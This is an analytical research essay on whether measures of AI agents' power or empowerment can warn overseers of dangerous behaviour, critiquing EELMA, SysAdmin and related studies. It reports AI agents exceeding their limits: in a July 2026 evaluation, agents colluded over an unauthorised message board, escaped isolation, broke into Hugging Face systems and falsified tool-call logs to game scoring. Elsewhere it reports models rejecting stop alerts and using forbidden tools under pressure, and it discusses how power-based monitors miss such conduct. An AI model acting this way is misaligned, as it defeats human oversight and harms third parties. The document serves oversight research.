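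Counting fails on paraphrases because it treats every new wording as a new state. If a description appears only once, the log contains only one action for it, and the mutual information is zero. EELMA handled paraphrases well in Gridworld, where the rewriting left the coordinates unchanged. In the Tower of Hanoi, its estimate fell by almost 90%. Some of the paraphrases were garbled, such as one that listed four disks as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first", so the text-embedding model may not be the only cause of the drop.

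On the Gridworld paraphrases, three text-embedding models gave typical errors of 0.034 to 0.054 bits, and the smallest model did best. Using one of them without further training doubled its error to 0.107 bits, nearly as large as the average value being estimated. Light retraining worked, but retraining the whole model, or just its last two layers, made the estimator collapse.

Song and colleagues also prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate empowerment from a definition and a summary of the logs. Its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high, while EELMA's were within 28 percent of the true values. The comparison is unfair to Gemini because the prompt set a scale of 0 to 10 and gave 3.25 and 4.80 as examples of good answers, when the true averages were below 0.3 bits.

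### Reasoning, memory and model size

The experimenters normally instructed agents to write out their reasoning before each move, a practice called chain-of-thought. When they removed that instruction, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Average reward also fell. The agents still had the same moves available, so empowerment in the original sense did not change.

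Changing the prompt raised the estimate about twentyfold from 0.01 bits, without giving the agent any new access. An overseer who took the original estimate as evidence that the agent was powerless would have been badly wrong.

Other changes had smaller effects. Letting the agent see its previous three steps raised the Tower of Hanoi empowerment estimate from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Adding boxes to the grid lowered effective empowerment even though the rules stayed the same, which fits language models' known difficulty with larger spatial puzzles. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher, but the Gemma and Llama models showed no clear trend with size.

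### Four websites

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. Song and colleagues used four of its domains: the code-hosting site GitLab, the discussion site Reddit, an online shop, and the administration pages of a shop. The table gives EELMA's estimate for each of three OpenAI models and the share of tasks the model completed.

| Domain | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
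|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42 bits, 11% | 0.51 bits, 14% | 0.38 bits, 12% |
| Reddit | 0.42 bits, 5% | 0.71 bits, 14% | 0.39 bits, 17% |
| Shopping Admin | 0.36 bits, 9% | 0.46 bits, 15% | 0.36 bits, 17% |
| Shopping | 0.50 bits, 16% | 0.69 bits, 13% | 0.55 bits, 15% |

In the first three domains, Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and reward. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because the study included so few models. The averages for the three OpenAI models alone give correlations in the same range, and with three models, two unrelated quantities will have a correlation of at least 0.83 about one time in five.

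The result also depends on how success is measured. The reward was discounted, so agents earned less for slower completions. On Reddit, o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o but took about 20 steps on average when it succeeded, compared with about 14 for GPT-4o. With the share of tasks completed in place of the reward, the correlation for the three OpenAI models stays high in GitLab, at 0.84, but is only 0.19 on Reddit and 0.29 in Shopping Admin. EELMA's estimates seem to reflect how quickly the agents completed tasks more than whether they completed them.

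In the Shopping domain, effective empowerment was almost unrelated to reward. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could already move around the site well enough and failed at other things, such as comparing prices. That explanation is plausible, and it would mean that an agent's control over a website doesn't always limit its success there.

With all four domains pooled and a fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, added, the rank correlation between estimated empowerment and reward was only 0.39. Pooling is a demanding test because a domain with higher empowerment estimates need not have easier tasks. Five simpler statistics, including the variety of an agent's actions and the number of different pages it visited, did worse, with correlations from −0.38 to 0.16. But with 16 combinations of model and domain, unrelated quantities would produce a correlation as strong as 0.39, positive or negative,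 about one time in seven.

### Errors that look like control

Qwen2.5-32B's empowerment estimate on Reddit was inflated because the model often left the test site. In 43 of 106 runs, it opened pages outside WebArena's copy of Reddit, more than twice the rate of any other model. Over half of these visits were to the real Reddit, and others were to its help pages or a blank page. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking but think the model mostly confused the copy with the original. Whether the model reached an outside page depended on what it typed, and these pages looked very different from those on the test site, so its actions appeared to have a large effect.

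This reading was misleading as a measure of ability, because wandering off did not help the agent complete its tasks. It was less clearly wrong as a measure of power, because the agent could reach places the test's designers had not meant it to visit, and an overseer would probably want to know that.

The other inflated estimate came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to help customers. The experimenters compared three sizes of Qwen2.5. In the airline domain, larger models had higher effective empowerment, as expected. In the retail domain, smaller models had higher effective empowerment because they made many invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages. If an agent makes 16 different mistakes equally often, and each produces its own error message, its actions carry 4 bits of information about the next observation, even though it has accomplished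 nothing.

The rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward across both domains was still 0.71, but this probably reflects a difference between the domains more than agreement within them. If all three models scored higher on both measures in the airline domain than in retail, the pooled rank correlation would be 0.77 even if the two measures ranked the models in the same order in airline and in opposite orders in retail. An evaluator could avoid giving credit for error messages by recording what changes in the customer database, but would then have to decide in advance which changes matter.

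### The log-in experiment

In the experiment most relevant to safety, Song and colleagues turned off WebArena's usual automatic login for the Shopping Admin tasks, so the agent had to find a page of usernames and passwords and enter the right ones before it could start work. The agent received no reward for finding the page or logging in.

GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20. EELMA was then used to estimate empowerment for each username or password that GPT-4o with memory had typed. The estimates, averaged within each run and then across runs, were 0.268 bits for valid entries and −0.094 bits for invalid ones. Averaging over individual entries instead gives a slightly larger gap.

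| What the agent typed | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 bits (458 entries) | 0.170 bits (22 entries) |
| Password | 0.210 bits (244 entries) | −0.152 bits (265 entries) |
| Either | 0.365 bits (702 entries) | −0.127 bits (287 entries) |

The difference is statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames, perhaps because only 22 usernames were wrong. Song and colleagues suggest that a username matters less because even a valid one gives no access without the right password. That could explain the weaker contrast between valid and invalid usernames, but it does not explain why valid usernames scored twice as high as valid passwords, even though the password completes the log-in.

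A likely explanation is that EELMA measures how much an action changes what one would expect to happen. Once the right username is on the screen, a successful log-in is already likely, so the password adds less information. If this explanation is right, a high reading indicates a decisive action, but not necessarily one that increases the agent's power. On the four-sure machine, for example, each command scores 2 bits but leaves the agent with no further control. Logging out might score as high as logging in. Showing that the agent had gained power would require comparing its average readings before and after logging in.

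It is also unclear whether valid log-in entries would stand out in a long record of ordinary work. The experiment compared them with invalid entries, but an overseer would need to distinguish them from everything else the agent does. GPT-4o's average estimate over all its actions in the normal version of Shopping Admin was 0.455 bits, higher than the 0.365 bits for valid entries here, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable because they come from different versions of the site.

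The agent's log-ins were expected and permitted, because the task required them and WebArena's standard instructions state where to find the passwords. Even if the method detected every log-in, it would not have detected misconduct, or the gains in "unexpected access or influence" that the ICML summary for general readers claims it highlights. An agent that had stolen an administrator's password could have produced much the same readings, so an overseer would need other information to tell the two cases apart and to deal with the false alarms that legitimate log-ins would cause.

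### Stated limits and later work

Song and colleagues are more cautious in their appendix on power-seeking, where they write that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is seeking power. They propose using EELMA for preliminary screening, to find influential behaviour without specifying in advance what to look for. They also acknowledge two limits of empowerment as a measure of power. First, having more options does not always mean having more power. In a salary negotiation, one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. Second, empowerment leaves out indirect power, such as influence over what other agents believe and decide. If an agent persuaded an employee to change a setting, its empowerment estimate might barely rise, especially if the change never appeared in the agent's own log.

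They also advise caution when agents fail at nearly everything, as the small models did in τ-bench's retail domain. That warning may apply more widely, because none of the three OpenAI models completed more than about 17 percent of the tasks in any WebArena domain. The models tested are also old. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and the newest, o3, dates from April 2025. More capable agents would make fewer invalid calls, which might make the empowerment estimates more accurate. They might also behave more predictably, which would lower their effective empowerment even as they achieved more.

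As of October 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated EELMA, published an estimate for a model released in 2026, or reported using the method in a live deployment. The abstract of an earlier version of *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, from NeurIPS 2025, recommended EELMA for monitoring agents in open-ended settings, but the log-in experiment is still the closest anyone has come to testing that use. The project plan included a second phase on power-seeking behaviour and on training agents to show less of it, but no results from that phase seem to have appeared.

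*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) cites EELMA's correlation with task performance, but trains a coding assistant to increase its user's empowerment. Ji and colleagues also cite EELMA, though their experiments involve games and robots. In a talk abstract that Princeton University (2026) circulated, Kincaid MacDonald describes "epistemic empowerment", which concerns an agent's ability to change its own beliefs by testing them. He reports that training language models to increase it improved their exploration and open-mindedness.

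*SysAdmin*, the test of power-seeking in a Linux environment, examines newer models but rates their behaviour directly. It found that gaming the task's specification and resisting changes to goals were more common than power-seeking. Nobody seems to have run EELMA on logs from this kind of test. Doing so would allow a check of whether its high estimates coincide with the actions that human judges consider power-seeking.

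## Whether a rising measure signals dangerous acquisition

An overseer who tracked an agent's estimated power and raised an alarm at every sharp rise would be relying on four premises:

1. A system that was going to do serious harm would first acquire power.
2. Acquiring power would raise the measure.
3. Ordinary work would seldom raise it as much.
4. The rise would show early enough for someone to act on it.

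If either of the first two is false, the alarm misses some dangerous systems. If the third is false, it goes off for harmless ones, and if the fourth is false, it goes off too late.

### Danger without acquisition

The first premise is weaker than the claim Thorstad attacks, that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. It requires only that dangerous systems acquire power on the way to causing harm, so an alarm can be useful even if such systems are rare. His scepticism still matters, because the rarer they are, the larger the share of alarms that will be false.

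Tarsney finds power-seeking easiest to predict when a system aims at near-absolute power, and such a system would have a lot to acquire first. But a system that wanted to divert money from an account it already managed might not need to acquire anything more.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes routes to disaster that need little autonomy from the AI system. A person may misuse a system that works exactly as intended, which gives power to the person but not necessarily to the system. Or institutions may gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until people can no longer take them back. AI systems then gain power through many small, authorised steps, none of which need be large enough to set off an alarm.

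### Harm that adds few options

Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital's computers reads patient files it has no reason to open. This breaches the patients' privacy immediately, but it doesn't let the agent do anything on the servers that it couldn't do before.

If one of the files contains a password, the agent gains power, but some measures would hardly rise. The standard version of POWER assumes the agent follows the best policy for each reward function, and that policy types the right password whether or not the agent has seen it. Finding the password therefore saves only a few steps. Turner and colleagues' other version, which counts only the policies an agent knows about, would rise.

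Destruction usually lowers the measure. An agent that can either keep or delete the only backup has 1 bit of empowerment over it, and none once the backup is gone. An overseer could set an alarm for falls as well as rises, but it would also go off for many ordinary irreversible acts, such as sending an invoice.

Influence over people is easy to leave out of the model. Suppose Ann is choosing between two suppliers and follows an agent's recommendation 95 percent of the time, whichever one it recommends. The agent has 0.71 bits of empowerment over her choice in a model that includes Ann, and none in a model that covers only the servers. Even the first model would not show a rise when the agent made a corrupt recommendation, because the agent gained its influence when Ann came to trust it. An independent helper, of the kind that defeats the AUP penalty, would also leave the agent's measured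 empowerment unchanged.

### Ordinary work that adds many options

An agent that switches from the two-sure machine to the four-sure machine gains the same empowerment and POWER whether its operator installed the better machine or the agent stole it, so a rise in either measure doesn't show whether the gain was authorized. The log-in experiment with EELMA had the same problem.

Harmless gains in power may often be larger than dangerous ones. When a developer lets an agent search the web or run its own programs, the agent probably gains more options than it would from a stolen password to a single mailbox. An overseer can record such upgrades and expect the measure to rise after each, but some gains come from the agent's ordinary work. Tarsney points out that free information can enlarge an agent's options. An agent that reads a database manual before repairing the database has gained power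 in this sense, and competent agents do this routinely.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes agents trained to play hide-and-seek. They earned points only for hiding or for finding each other, but the hiders learned to lock movable blocks into barriers and the seekers learned to use ramps. The hiders took control of the blocks only because it helped them play well. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a company's supply chain, where gathering resources and keeping options open would be effective whatever the system's motives. A large rise in measured power is therefore common among agents that are good at their jobs, which is a serious problem for the third premise.

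### Rises that come late or never

An agent that discovers an unknown security flaw can gain a lot of power in one step. If the overseer's model of the world leaves out the flaw, the calculated power will be too low until somebody corrects the model, which may be after the agent has used the flaw. Estimating power from logs doesn't require such a model, but it requires enough records to average over, and an agent can do a lot of damage while the overseer collects them.

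If an agent already holds power but does not use it, the measure does not rise. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents were plausibly able to set up a very small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without anyone knowing, and plausibly had a motive to do so. Most of that ability presumably came from access the companies had given them, so an alarm based on weekly changes in the measure would have had little to detect.

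The overseer would face two problems if it limited the level of power instead of watching for changes. An agent that administers servers would be over any useful limit from its first day. Estimates of effective empowerment could also be low for agents that leave most of their power unused, so the limit could miss them.

### The intrusion of July 2026

One incident from 2026 tests all four premises. OpenAI was testing how well several models, with reduced safeguards, could hack into prepared targets. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

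Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

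Nobody appears to have published an estimate of these agents' empowerment, POWER or attainable utility, so one can only reason about what such a measure would have shown.

The incident supports the idea that agents acquire power before doing harm. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. That is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, although the agents' goal was only to pass a test.

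Measuring each agent's power separately might have missed part of the group's gain. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. For example, some volunteered to try to take down their own target program, with no way to restore it if the experiment failed. An agent that did this gave up some of its own options while the group learned something, so its measured power could have fallen as the group's rose. To capture the full gain, an overseer would have had to know that the agents were cooperating and measure them as a single agent.

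The setting also made dangerous gains look like ordinary work. Each agent was assigned to exploit a piece of software. Taking control of the prepared target, as assigned, might have raised the measure about as much as taking control of a Hugging Face server, which was an attack on another company.

Most of the time to act passed before the agents made their largest gains. An agent left the first message on 12 May. By late May an OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. The agents obtained working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, ran commands on the company's servers on 11 July, and had administrator-level access to several groups of servers on 12 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. A rising measure in May would have helped only if the people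 who saw it had stopped the runs.

OpenAI says that its present monitoring system, which reads the reasoning agents write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The system was not running on these evaluations. This is OpenAI's retrospective account of its own product, and METR did not set out to check it. The claim is plausible, though, because METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Their reasoning therefore contained evidence that the attack was not permitted, a kind of evidence the power measures do not use.

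Logs can also be false, and an estimate of power based on false logs would be wrong too. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified some tool calls, so the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The instances METR saw were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

### What "dangerous" includes

Whether a gain in power is dangerous depends on at least four facts that the measures do not record: whether anyone authorised it, whether the task needed it, whether people can reverse it, and whether it leaves others worse off. The following examples concern an agent that administers a company's servers.

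| Event | Agent's power | Authorised | Needed | Reversible | Do others lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its operator gives it a second server for backups | rises | yes | yes | yes | no |
| It locks out all other users during an attack, as instructed | rises | yes | yes | yes | yes, briefly |
| It creates a spare account for itself in case it loses the first | rises | no | no | yes, if someone notices | perhaps |
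| It copies the company's private data to an outside computer | may barely change | no | no | no | yes |

The agent's power rises most clearly in the two cases that are plainly acceptable. Power measures partly reflect reversibility, since an agent that cannot undo an act has lost options. But they reflect what the agent can undo, not what its operators can.

Heitzig and Potham remark in a footnote that it is debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people's power rises along with its own. Finding out whether people are gaining or losing power would require measuring their power, not just the robot's.

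People who study real incidents already look mainly at whether the agent had permission. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* rates each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope and on what it did to avoid detection. In twenty-five of the listed incidents, the agent did both. Neither rating depends on how much power the agent gained.

### Subtracting what the task requires

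A defender of the measures could reply that the alarm should go off only for power beyond what the task requires. This would remove many false alarms, but the requirement is difficult to state in bits. An agent whose only job is to produce outcome A needs just a single button that produces A, so the job requires zero empowerment. The requirement is above zero only when the job varies. An agent that must produce A or B, depending on what a customer orders, needs 1 bit. The requirement therefore depends on the range of jobs the agent might receive, including emergencies that nobody has described.

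A total can also stay the same when an agent exchanges some abilities for others. If this agent gave up A and B for certain control of C and D, the total would show no excess, even though the agent could no longer do its job and could now do two things nobody asked for.

Listing the permitted abilities one by one avoids both difficulties. Computer security has long done this under the principle of least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions its work requires. A company with such a list can raise an alarm whenever an agent goes beyond it, without estimating the agent's power. An estimate could still help rank the breaches by seriousness, or reveal that several harmless-looking permissions together allow much more than their author realised.

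Every candidate for writing the list has a weakness. The company that uses the agent knows the work best, but it suffers the delays when the agent lacks a permission, while customers or the public may bear much of the harm when the agent has too many. The developer knows the model's abilities but has a commercial interest in letting it do more. A regulator or outside auditor is more independent but cannot know the daily work of every server. The most practical choice is probably for the company to set the level and an outsider to check it, with a named person responsible for each exception. The agent should not set the level, although it may be the only one that knows which permission an overnight repair needs.

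### Scoring behaviour: SysAdmin

*SysAdmin*, published in July 2026, measures excess in an agent's actions rather than in what it could do. It counts only what goes beyond the minimum resources and permissions each task requires. The agent works in an isolated Linux system, writes a reason for each command, and receives ten tasks in a row within one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task.

The researchers chose tasks that an agent could finish without gaining power but where more power might seem useful. In one, the agent must allow only key-based log-ins. If it also adds its own key to the administrator's account, it goes beyond the task. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the records and flagged five kinds of unnecessary action: self-preservation, greater autonomy, acquisition of resources, changes to the environment, and concealment.

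Seven models attempted each of the ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 runs. The instructions included a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests, a warning that someone would review its work for shortcuts, both, or neither. The judge flagged 2.00 percent of runs with neither, 1.00 percent with the threat alone, 2.14 percent with the warning alone, and 2.14 percent with both, so the threat had no clear effect.

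In total, the judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82 percent. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of them and rejected 11. The researchers used the reviewers' decisions to correct each model's rate.

| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% |

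The highest figure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's, is doubtful. The model often started later tasks on the list without instructions and invented the requirements, and the researchers attribute some of its flagged behaviour to confusion rather than strategy. Their correction also assumes that the judge wrongly flagged behaviour at the same rate for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 24 of the 51 flags, and if all 11 rejected flags were among them, its rate would be about 3.3 percent.

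As a positive control, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, go beyond its tasks and persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, and human reviewers agreed. This is good evidence that the judge detects blatant power-seeking, but little evidence of whether it detects subtle cases.

The low rates therefore depend on how many subtle cases the judge missed. Reviewers checked 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge had passed and found nothing wrong. They then checked an unreported number of others and assumed that all 2,749 unflagged tasks were harmless. At the usual 95 percent level, a clean sample of 51 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.7 percent, or about 157 missed cases, which is nearly four times as many as the reviewers confirmed. The extra checks must lower this limit, but we can't calculate by how much.

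Some choices about what to count also lowered the rates. The judge did not flag unneeded use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. The rates also excluded refusals to stop. When the researchers sent a security alert with an agreed code, telling the agent to abandon its task, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of the alerts and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs. Both questioned whether the alert was genuine, which may be reasonable caution. The researchers scored these refusals separately as resistance to goal modification, although their own definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination and evading oversight.

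Longer or harder tasks may lead to more of the behaviour. The judge flagged 8.7 percent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. The researchers suggest testing over days or weeks, since ten short tasks may give an agent little reason to build up power.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) used a different design and reported far higher figures. It gave agents a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same job, explicitly warned them not to use the harmful one, and then applied pressure, such as a shortage of time or resources. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79.0 percent of cases. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, although the warning about its consequences was the same.

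In this test, the safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish the job only with the forbidden tool. A judge who asked only whether the task required the action might have approved it. *SysAdmin* used tasks that an agent could finish by the permitted route, so the two sets of rates don't contradict each other. They suggest that an agent that rarely oversteps when the permitted route works may do so often when that route fails.

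### What each approach could catch

A judge that reviews an agent's behaviour can detect small violations that hardly change the agent's power, such as acquiring a spare account it doesn't need. If the judge has the agent's instructions, it can also tell whether the operator supplied a password or the agent took it. But it can judge only what the agent has done. An estimate of capacity could show that an obedient agent already has enough access to delete every backup, provided the evaluator knew what the agent's untried commands would do.

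The July incident is a reason to measure both behaviour and ability. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. The models' underlying abilities presumably changed much less, so a measure of ability would have missed most of this drop. But testing behaviour only under the public settings would have missed most of the danger.

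An estimate of capacity is most useful before deployment, when someone is deciding how much access to give an agent. During deployment, a judge that reads the agent's commands and reasoning has more of the relevant facts. Both methods are unreliable when records are falsified, and both miss influence over people whose actions are not recorded.

### How many alarms would be real

Even an alarm that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an alarm detects 90 percent of the dangerous sessions but also sounds in 5 percent of the safe ones. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the error rates of a power-based alarm. In 100,000 sessions the results would be:

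| Sessions | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8 percent, are real. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take nearly 850 hours, and reviewers who found nothing wrong 98 times in 100 might well stop looking carefully.

Where 1 session in 1,000 is dangerous, better detection would barely help. Even if the alarm caught every dangerous session, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more, but it would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.09 percent for half of the alarms to be real. That rate would be hard to reach with a measure that rises whenever an agent receives a tool or reads a manual. The judge in *SysAdmin* wrongly flagged about 0.4 percent of harmless tasks. If it kept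 that rate and caught every dangerous session, about 20 percent of its alarms would be real.

A second check on the sessions that set off the first alarm can also help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first alarm's, it would leave 81 real alarms and about 250 false ones, so about 24 percent would be real. Two power measures would not be independent, since a new permission would raise both. Checking whether anyone had authorised the gain would be better, because it uses information the first alarm lacks.

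The result also depends on where the alarm runs. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation, and about 700 of them joined the attack, so perhaps 1 to 3 percent were dangerous. With the original error rates, between 15 and 36 percent of the alarms would have been real. That might be good enough for evaluations with reduced safeguards, where a pause does little harm. In ordinary office work, the same alarm would interrupt 1 safe session in 20.

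## Measuring the power that people keep

Another proposal is to measure the power of the people around the agent, since an alarm based on the agent's own power would go off mostly for harmless agents. If the danger is that people lose control over their own affairs, a fall in their power reflects that harm more directly than a rise in the agent's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also think such a measure could track gradual losses of control.

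### When an agent's gain is not a person's loss

An agent can gain power without anyone losing any. Suppose Ann works at the two-sure machine and her assistant acquires a four-sure machine. Ann can still choose between A and B, and if the assistant lets her use the new machine, she gains power too. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that does research and tells people everything it finds. If only the robot can understand some of the findings, people still gain power, though perhaps less than the robot does.

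A person can also lose power when the agent gains none, as when an assistant accidentally breaks Ann's machine and takes away her choice. Oberman notes that people's unaided skills fade when they stop using them, which can happen even if the AI system has no incentive to make people dependent.

How much power people keep, as measured, can depend on what is assumed about the agent. Suppose an agent copies an administrator's password and never uses it. Heitzig and Potham's measure is based on the agent's actual policy, so the administrators are as powerful as before. Under Oberman's measure, which assumes the worst, they have lost a lot of power because the agent could lock them out at any time. But a worst-case measure would fall just as far if the company had given the agent the password for legitimate work, so it would bring back the false alarms.

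### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

Most work on human empowerment has used it as a goal for assistants, not as a warning sign. An assistant that tries to keep a person's options open doesn't have to guess what she wants. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that calculates that a person would have more empowerment if two more doors were open. They replaced channel capacity with a measure that takes less computation, which is how varied the final states are when the person acts at random. They believe their method was the first to use the idea of empowerment successfully with real users. The method did not outperform an assistant that knew the person's goal, so it is mainly useful when the goal is hard to infer.

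In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) made the calculation easier to scale. Their program uses the same kind of comparison as EELMA to estimate how much the person's actions affect the future, and this estimate is the assistant's reward. The assistant therefore learns to create situations in which the person's actions matter. They also proved the link between effective empowerment and average reward that Song and colleagues later adapted.

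*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to coding assistants, which often write a long block of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. The researchers trained an assistant to write only the predictable part and then stop. For each training example, they cut off a human-written program at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of each successive piece of text. The assistant learned to continue as long as the combined probability stayed above a threshold. For instance, if the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the assistant writes the first three, which have a combined probability of 0.77. Adding the fourth would lower it to 0.23.

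In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted a larger share. In tests where another language model played the programmer, the success rate on hard problems was on average 192 percent higher than with an ordinarily fine-tuned assistant. These results are good evidence that an assistant should stop where the person has a decision to make. They are weaker evidence about power, because the training used the predictability of text as a stand-in for empowerment, and predictable code can still contain a choice that matters. The study also did not test whether programmers who had used the assistant for a year could do less without it.

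### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that empowers its user may take power from other people, even if it doesn't know they exist. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, so the rest of the team has trouble arranging its own work.

They define the harm by comparing two assistants in the same world:

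bystander's loss = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

Both terms are discounted totals of effective empowerment over time. The reference assistant might, for example, act at random. The researchers prove that the bystander loses overall if the trained assistant often enough chooses actions that help the user but harm the bystander. Suppose it makes 10 more such choices than the reference assistant, each taking at least 0.2 bits from the bystander. If everything else it does gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander is worse off. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

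Yang and colleagues generated small grids in which a user and a bystander each tried to reach changing goals while an assistant moved boxes. The trained assistant lowered the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same grids, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

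Any decrease, however small, counts under their definition, so these rates do not measure how much power bystanders lost. Effective empowerment can also fall for a harmless reason. If an assistant clears a direct route to the bystander's goal and she always takes it, she may become more predictable even though she is better off. The bystanders also followed fixed policies, whereas real people might move the box back or complain. Still, the experiments show that measuring only the user's power is not safe.

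### Adding up power across people and over time

Including everyone requires a way to combine their power. Heitzig and Potham start from individual power, their weighted count of the goals a person could attain, and combine it like this:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here *I* is each person's individual power, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ (xi) determines how strongly the measure penalizes inequality. Two of the conditions the formula must meet are that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, and that adding an all-powerful person does not change it.

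| Individual power | Simple sum | P with ξ = 1 | P with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people with 1 bit each | 3 bits | −0.58 | 0.42 |
| One with 0 bits, two with 4 bits each | 8 bits | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Two people with 1 bit each | 2 bits | 0 | 1 |

With ξ = 1, taking one person's last bit counts as an improvement if the other two gain enough, but with ξ = 2 it doesn't, however much they gain. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k others who also start with 1 bit can never make up for such a loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, and the result would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people.

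The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. P is higher for two people with 1 bit each than for three, because each additional person with finite power lowers it. Someone who dies must therefore stay in the calculation with very little power, or her death would count as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population and about who counts as human are likely to arise when the method covers very large groups.

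They combine power over time in a similar way:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

P is now the combined power at each future time t, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The parameter η (eta) penalises periods of low power, and ρ (rho) penalises uncertainty. With η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, two periods with P = 1 score 0, while a period with P = 0 followed by one with P = 2 scores −0.32. A robot that reduces people's power now must therefore increase it later by more than the reduction to make up for the loss.

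### What a robot would do with this objective

Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that tends to choose actions leading to higher L. It doesn't always choose the highest, because the measure will probably leave out some important aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised L might damage those aspects. Heitzig and Potham derived the robot's behaviour mathematically in small examples and left tests in larger environments to later work.

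In one example, the robot will carry out order A or B, but the person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time. The robot can require her to repeat the order before it acts. With a discount factor of 0.99, her capability (the discounted probability that she gets what she wants) depends on how many times in a row she must give the same order:

| Matching orders required | Capability |
|---|---|
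| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |

The robot therefore asks for confirmation once. Asking again would prevent a few more mistakes, but the delay and the chance of an error while confirming would outweigh that benefit. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment does not account for her mistakes.

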